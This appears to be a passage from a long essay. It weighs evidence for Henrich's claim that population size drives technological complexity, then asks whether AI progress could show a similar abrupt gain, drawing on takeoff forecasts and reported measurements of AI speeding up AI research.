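For the hard skill, each learner has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surpassing the original. At least one learner does so in about 74 percent of generations when there are 4,000 learners, but in about 24 percent when there are 800. The same loss of contact can therefore ruin a hard skill while an easy one keeps improving. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared. People would eventually settle for a simpler tool, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

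### Were the lost skills the hard ones?

Bone points are the only tools that archaeologists are sure the Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) notes that the Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes. This is a serious problem for the model, which predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. A population large enough to preserve canoe-building should have been able to preserve bone points. Henrich thinks less of the canoes, which he describes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim alongside and pull.

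People may have stopped making bone points because they no longer needed them, perhaps after they gave up sewing warm clothes. Fishing may not have been worth the effort, since seals and shellfish already supplied plenty of protein. Britain's first farmers apparently ate no seafood, even near the coast, while their population was growing.

Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Its foragers lived on a colder coast and, like the Tasmanians, ate seals, birds and shellfish, yet they had bows, seal nets, sewn clothing and four kinds of barbed spear. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Such tools were evidently useful on a cold coast, so a purely environmental explanation looks less convincing.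 But two places can differ in many ways besides population, and one comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Who learns from whom

The model also requires learners to find and copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, or only the most common method, a larger population would bring no benefit.

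Henrich had considered this in 2004. He assumed that people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and a parent otherwise, which multiplies the right side of the equation by *p*. With *p* at 0.2, skills improve or decay one-fifth as fast, but the critical population stays the same. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to Vaesen by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, adds that foragers often learn from their parents first and switch later if they meet someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, boys and young men learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich's argument is stronger, since even a little learning from experts is enough for his result.

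His argument is weaker when he treats skill as depending only on the teacher and luck, because people can also practise. A community that lost its best net-makers might spend more time on nets or accept slightly worse ones, especially if it now had fewer people to feed. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that the model works as claimed only if some people are implausibly skilled.

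The anthropologist Dwight Read offers a counterexample in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The Polar Inuit and an Inuit group in eastern Greenland each had only a few hundred people, yet both made complex equipment. In Henrich's equation, with *β* set to 1, 300 learners can maintain skills with an *α* of up to about 6.3, compared with 7.3 for 800 learners. By this equation, the Inuit should have had simpler equipment than the Tasmanians.

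But the Polar Inuit also lost technology. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and the survivors had no kayaks or bows until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them to make both again about forty years later. A small group can evidently keep complex tools for a long time and then lose them within a few years. In Henrich's model, technology is lost because average skill declines over many generations, but a sudden loss like this one doesn't require such a decline. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* lists chance losses of this kind among the reasons small societies have simpler technology, along with incomplete teaching and a shortage of inventors.

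### Counting tools in many societies

Islands make good tests because the sea limits contact. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing technology of ten Oceanian societies at about the time Europeans first arrived. They counted the types of tool in each society and the working parts in each type. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited crab trap can have 16.

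Larger populations had more types of tool, and their tools had more parts on average. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between the two, the number of types roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in population. The relationship held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society.

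Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relationship among farmers and herders, but most studies of foragers did not. The table lists the main tests that Collard and colleagues reviewed in 2016. Each test compared population with at least one other explanation.

| Societies | Number | Did population predict technology? | What else did? |
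|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing and farming societies in Oceania | 10 | Yes | – |
| Farmers and herders | 40 | Yes | – |
| Foragers worldwide | 20 | No | Risk of food shortage |
| Foragers in western North America | 85 | No | Environmental risk |
| Foragers on several continents | 49 | Not after allowing for risk and mobility | Risk of food shortage |
| Makers of stone points in Texas, 13,000–400 years ago | One region over time | No | Global temperature |

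Risk could matter because a failed hunt is more dangerous where food is scarce. A specialized tool that rarely fails is then worth the effort of making, and such tools usually have more parts. An Arctic seal hunter has more reason to carry an elaborate harpoon than someone in a rainforest has to carry an elaborate digging stick.

Henrich and colleagues answer that the forager studies used the wrong population. A band of 200 people who regularly meet their neighbours may share techniques with thousands, so a census of the band is a poor measure of *N*. Kline and Boyd's island study avoids much of this problem. The objection is reasonable, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because hardly anyone has measured *N*. Collard and colleagues add that foragers usually live more densely in productive environments, yet have simpler tools there. Measurement error could explain the results only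 if connected populations were larger where food is scarce. That is possible, since people in poor environments may travel further and rely on more distant friends, but Henrich would need evidence for it.

Specialization could also explain the results for farmers. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can learn techniques that nobody would otherwise have time for. Neither study of food producers accounted for this. Specialization would still be an effect of having more people, but it wouldn't work through the lucky copies in Henrich's model.

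### Population and the first beads

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) used a similar model to explain why art, ornaments and advanced weapons appeared earlier in some regions than in others. In their model, children copy a parent and may then copy someone more skilled. People also move between groups, which raises skill as a larger single population would.

They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density Europe had when these practices arrived there. The estimated dates matched the appearance of the practices in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. African populations did not fall below that density between 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, even though many of the practices temporarily disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa in that period.

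Later genetic estimates fit even less well, suggesting that Africa's population was shrinking when the practices first appeared and that Europe's was near a historic low when they arrived there. Shellfish size provides a separate check on population, because heavy gathering leaves fewer large shellfish. In South Africa, average shellfish size did not change until the Later Stone Age, well after the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort industries had ended. This weakens the idea that changes in population size explain those industries, although groups could have lost contact with each other without shrinking.

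Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's account of loss largely held when skills followed a bell curve, but that Powell's population effect disappeared when learners chose teachers at random or followed the majority. Assuming that people choose good teachers makes loss less likely, so the assumption is cautious in a model of loss, but in a model of progress it makes the desired result easier to get.

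### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of two to 16, and showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make it and fall back on the arrowhead.

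Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) tested chains of learners, in which each generation taught the next. Learners who could study the work of five predecessors became better at an image-editing task than those who could study only one. When the first generation received expert training in tying knots, the skill also decayed more slowly with five teachers than with one.

Having more people to copy doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants tried to make paper planes that flew further. The planes improved over the generations when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. The larger selections included better planes, but the participants may have had too much to remember. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) accepted that cues such as prestige might help people in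 larger groups choose whom to copy, though their experiment had not tested this.

Some isolation can also be useful. Derex and Boyd reported in 2016 that partly separated groups developed more complex solutions than groups in which everyone could always see everyone else's work. Members of the fully connected groups tended to copy the same early success and so explored fewer alternatives, while those in partly separated groups followed different paths and could later combine what they had found. Separation may therefore produce more variety, but groups need occasional contact to benefit from it, which complete isolation, as in Tasmania, rules out.

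These experiments show that the number of teachers and the pattern of contact can affect technology when people's brains are alike. We can't infer from them how large the effect was over thousands of years, because the tasks are short and the participants already know a great deal.

### Separated continents

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) took the idea that more people produce more inventions, which then feed more people, and applied it to whole continents. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provided a rough test by separating the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island.

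When Europeans began to reconnect these regions around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The regions rank in roughly the same order by size, and presumably by population when the seas rose.

Kremer also used population density as a measure of technology. Density follows the same order for the three largest regions, from nearly five people per square kilometre in the Old World to less than 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania fits this order poorly, since Henrich's figure of 4,000 people on 67,800 square kilometres gives a density of about 0.06, higher than that of Australia, much of which is desert. Density therefore reflects the land as well as technology. The Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and five regions are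 too few to separate these advantages from the effect of population.

### From human populations to chimpanzees

The explorers who met the Tasmanians had ocean-going ships and guns, while the Tasmanians had wooden spears. No known difference in brains accounts for this contrast, so differences in history, environment and contact can produce an enormous technological gap within one species. We can't attribute the whole gap to population. The fivefold difference in tool types between Malekula and Hawaii is a better guide to the possible effect of population size, though specialists may account for some of that difference.

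A larger population of chimpanzees would not necessarily build ships. Henrich assumes that all humans have the same evolved abilities, and in his model those abilities help to determine *α* and *β*. The critical population rises exponentially with *α*/*β*. If chimpanzees copied the hard skill in the earlier table with an *α*/*β* of 16 instead of 8, they would need about five million learners instead of 1,700, but fewer than 300,000 live in the wild. They would also have to recognise the most skilled individual and be able to learn from it. Contact between chimpanzee groups may help to spread techniques, but nobody has measured *α* and *β* for chimpanzees, so we don't know whether any realistic population would be large enough.

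## How far AI development resembles human evolution

If humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly because knowledge built up over generations, AI developers start from a very different position, because a language model learns from books, code and websites that already contain much of what people have found out. The fourth step of the argument is that AI development resembles human evolution closely enough to produce a similar abrupt gain in ability. This step therefore depends on what made the human gain abrupt and whether anything similar applies to AI.

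### Learning from a full library

One participant in the takeoff debate uses the cultural intelligence hypothesis to argue that AI will progress gradually. In this view, chimpanzees had little worth learning from one another, so better learning skills were of little use to them, and without those skills they never built up knowledge worth learning. Once hominins got past this obstacle, their skills and knowledge could increase together. Language models never had this obstacle because the knowledge already existed. Training has always rewarded them for making better use of text, so their abilities should rise steadily.

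This fits Christiano's view that evolution began selecting for the relevant skills late, while developers select for usefulness from the start. But having access to a library doesn't guarantee being able to use it. The same participant concedes that AI could gain this ability suddenly, but thinks that unlikely, mainly because language models had improved steadily until then. A reader objected that text is only one kind of training data. Another kind might speed up AI progress the way farming sped up human technology, which took off long after people had language.

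The argument also applies only until AI systems have learned most of what people know, which is about when takeoff begins. The stock of human knowledge stays roughly fixed until AI systems add a lot to it themselves, so an AI at this point must discover new things to get much further. We can't tell how fast it will do so from smooth progress through existing knowledge.

### What evolution threw away

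Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a different reason to distrust the comparison. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general jump in an AI's abilities.) Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. In his view, human progress jumped when culture began to pass on more of what people learned, although individual brains had been improving smoothly.

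AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them, so they don't waste learning on this scale. They start each new model from scratch, but they use much more computing power each time. If every model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest. Reusing their training perfectly would therefore bring a modest gain, much smaller than the one culture brought.

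Pope's calculation treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, an assumption nobody can check. Culture also seems to have started slowly. Hominins passed on the skill of making handaxes for more than 1.4 million years and improved it very little, so for most of that time, only a tiny share of their learning must have led to lasting improvements. If so, human culture escaped evolution's bottleneck less suddenly than Pope suggests, and the human case is an even weaker precedent for a sudden jump.

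However, AI systems have some advantages over humans. Developers already copy trained models exactly, so the current trend includes the benefits of copying. Pooling what the copies learn separately would be a bigger change. A conversation with a language model doesn't normally alter the model, so other copies can't use what one copy works out unless developers record it and use it in training. This resembles the waste in evolution. If AI systems merged what millions of copies learned each day, they might cross a threshold of their own. The gain would depend on how much useful learning is currently lost.

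Pope also thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to prepare for because researchers can already experiment with weaker versions. But a takeoff could be far less abrupt than a 100,000-fold speed-up and still leave people very little time to react.

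### From brain size to computing power

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used chimpanzees to estimate how quickly AI might improve. He estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. That period ends roughly when takeoff, in the sense used so far, begins.

By his figures, a human brain has about three times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a chimpanzee's. Perhaps a model three times larger would then be enough to go from 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to

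model size × amount of training data.

Under a common rule for efficient training, a model three times larger should also get three times as much data. Training then takes nine times as much computing power, which Davidson rounds to ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes

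ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years.

The chimpanzee comparison supplies five assumptions:

1. A chimpanzee-sized brain could not do 20 percent of the tasks, even if evolution had shaped it for them.
2. A brain with three times as many synapses can do all of them.
3. The extra synapses make the difference, rather than wiring, a longer childhood or culture.
4. Tripling the parameters of an AI model has much the same effect as tripling the synapses of a brain.
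5. Abilities rise together on a single scale, so no large group of tasks lags far behind.

Christiano would reject the first, since he expects a chimpanzee-sized system built for useful work to be very useful. The evidence on wiring and culture makes the third doubtful. As for the fourth, GPT-4 was about 1,200 times as large as GPT-2 by the unofficial estimate, or more than six triplings. None of them took a model from doing very few tasks to doing all of them. A later tripling might, but the brain comparison gives no reason to expect it at any particular size.

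Davidson also extrapolated from the relationship between brain size and IQ in living people. If a brain 10 percent larger goes with 5 extra IQ points, tripling the brain would add nearly 60. Like the earlier extrapolation from the UK Biobank data, this one is unreliable because it goes so far outside the normal human range.

He acknowledged that the brain comparisons don't account for the problem with the fifth assumption. AI can be far better than people at tasks with plentiful data or easily checked answers, and much worse at others. His best guess was that crossing the gap would require 10,000 times as much "effective" compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold.

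| Extra effective compute needed | Time if it grows 5 times a year | Time if it grows 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (chimpanzee comparison) | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times (Davidson's best guess) | 5.7 years | 2 years |

Davidson gave about even odds that the period would last less than three years, and a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within another year. The size of the gap depends partly on the chimpanzee comparison, but the growth rates come from computer chips, spending and algorithms, and we can't learn about those from human evolution.

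### A brain-like design

The decisive improvement may come from a design that developers aren't using yet. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects a more brain-like kind of AI to overtake them abruptly. He argues that the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, that its plan has to fit in a small genome, and that not much evolved between chimpanzees and us. Yet with this one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered.

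Language models gain broad abilities early by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take them beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it might seem unimpressive for years. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In such a system, reaching the level of a skilled human takes most of the effort, and going far beyond it takes little more.

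Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like AI looked clearly promising, it would need at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. This research might take two years, or almost no time. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could be powerful enough to train an AI of human ability. This takeoff would not require an AI that improves itself, because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, would already be low.

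Christiano's reasoning suggests that developers could use speed, copying and extra size early on to make up for a design's weaknesses, so the design should become useful gradually. Byrnes answers that something would still have to hold it back for a long time after it had begun to do impressive work, and he can't see what that would be. This is a fair challenge, but bottlenecks are hard to foresee in a design that nobody has built. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, though he counts wheels on suitcases among the exceptions.

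The history of technology complicates Byrnes's use of the human brain as evidence. People had brains of modern size for nearly 300,000 years before they farmed, and isolated groups sometimes lost techniques. Farming and rockets therefore show what many brains can achieve over a very long time, not what one brain can work out alone. A brain-like AI could skip most of that wait by reading what people already know, and Byrnes imagines a million fast copies working together. If he is right about the design, human culture would make the takeoff faster. But human evolution doesn't show whether researchers are close to finding that design, and his rough estimate was 5 to 25 years.

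### Steady scores and faster research

If AI were repeating the rise of humans in a single step, we might expect a leap in overall test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 percent faster, though the two versions may not be fully comparable. These figures look like steady progress, perhaps with a slight acceleration.

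Anthropic's version shows a much larger change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

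Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the project in Kokotajlo's scenario also builds its lead through this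 kind of secrecy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's overall estimate that AI progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even a real doubling could be the temporary effect of one unusually large improvement rather than a lasting acceleration. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the models behind it are unreleased, as The Indian Express reports. A single jump would look more like crossing a threshold, while a lasting acceleration would look more like AI helping to build better AI.

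OpenAI's figures show that this help is uneven. Its *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Davidson warned about such differences when he questioned the single scale of ability. OpenAI's specialists also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its newest models.

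Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared two estimates of the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from test scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work. The lower estimate may be too pessimistic if some tasks were impossible or if employees gave harder tasks to better agents, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat test scores as a direct measure of AI's usefulness.

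If METR is right about what caused the acceleration, these results contradict Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming libraries and search engines. They don't test his main claim, because nobody has built the design he has in mind.

Particular measures can still change abruptly. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar results, but GPT-6.2 did much better, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. While the results were flat, developers were making models more useful through later stages of training. Someone who followed only the first stage would have seen a long standstill and then a leap, much as an archaeologist can miss advances that left no trace in stone. The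 philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured the results, and the company admits that it had little unseen text to test with.

### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI helps researchers improve AI, steady progress could become much faster without any sudden discovery. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would imply. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If the growth of training compute stays the same, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of improvement is proportional to

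√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model estimated about twelve times.

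The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation. People may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI, and the square root is a simplifying assumption. If labour's exponent were two thirds instead of one half, methods could improve two to three times as fast with only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Yudkowsky described this kind of feedback in 2013, but with an unknown constant where Cotra uses current data. Whether the acceleration continues depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old pace, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much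 of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

The steady rise of the Epoch index supports Christiano's expectation that AI becomes useful gradually. But the index covers models that learned largely from human knowledge and worked with human researchers. Above the human level, AI would have to find more of its own knowledge and might direct more of its own development, so progress could become faster or slower than the past trend. An abrupt gain on one test wouldn't be enough to disprove Christiano's view, because it might come from a single improvement in training that does little for research in general. Evolution provides no evidence about progress above the human level, since it has never produced a species more capable than ours.
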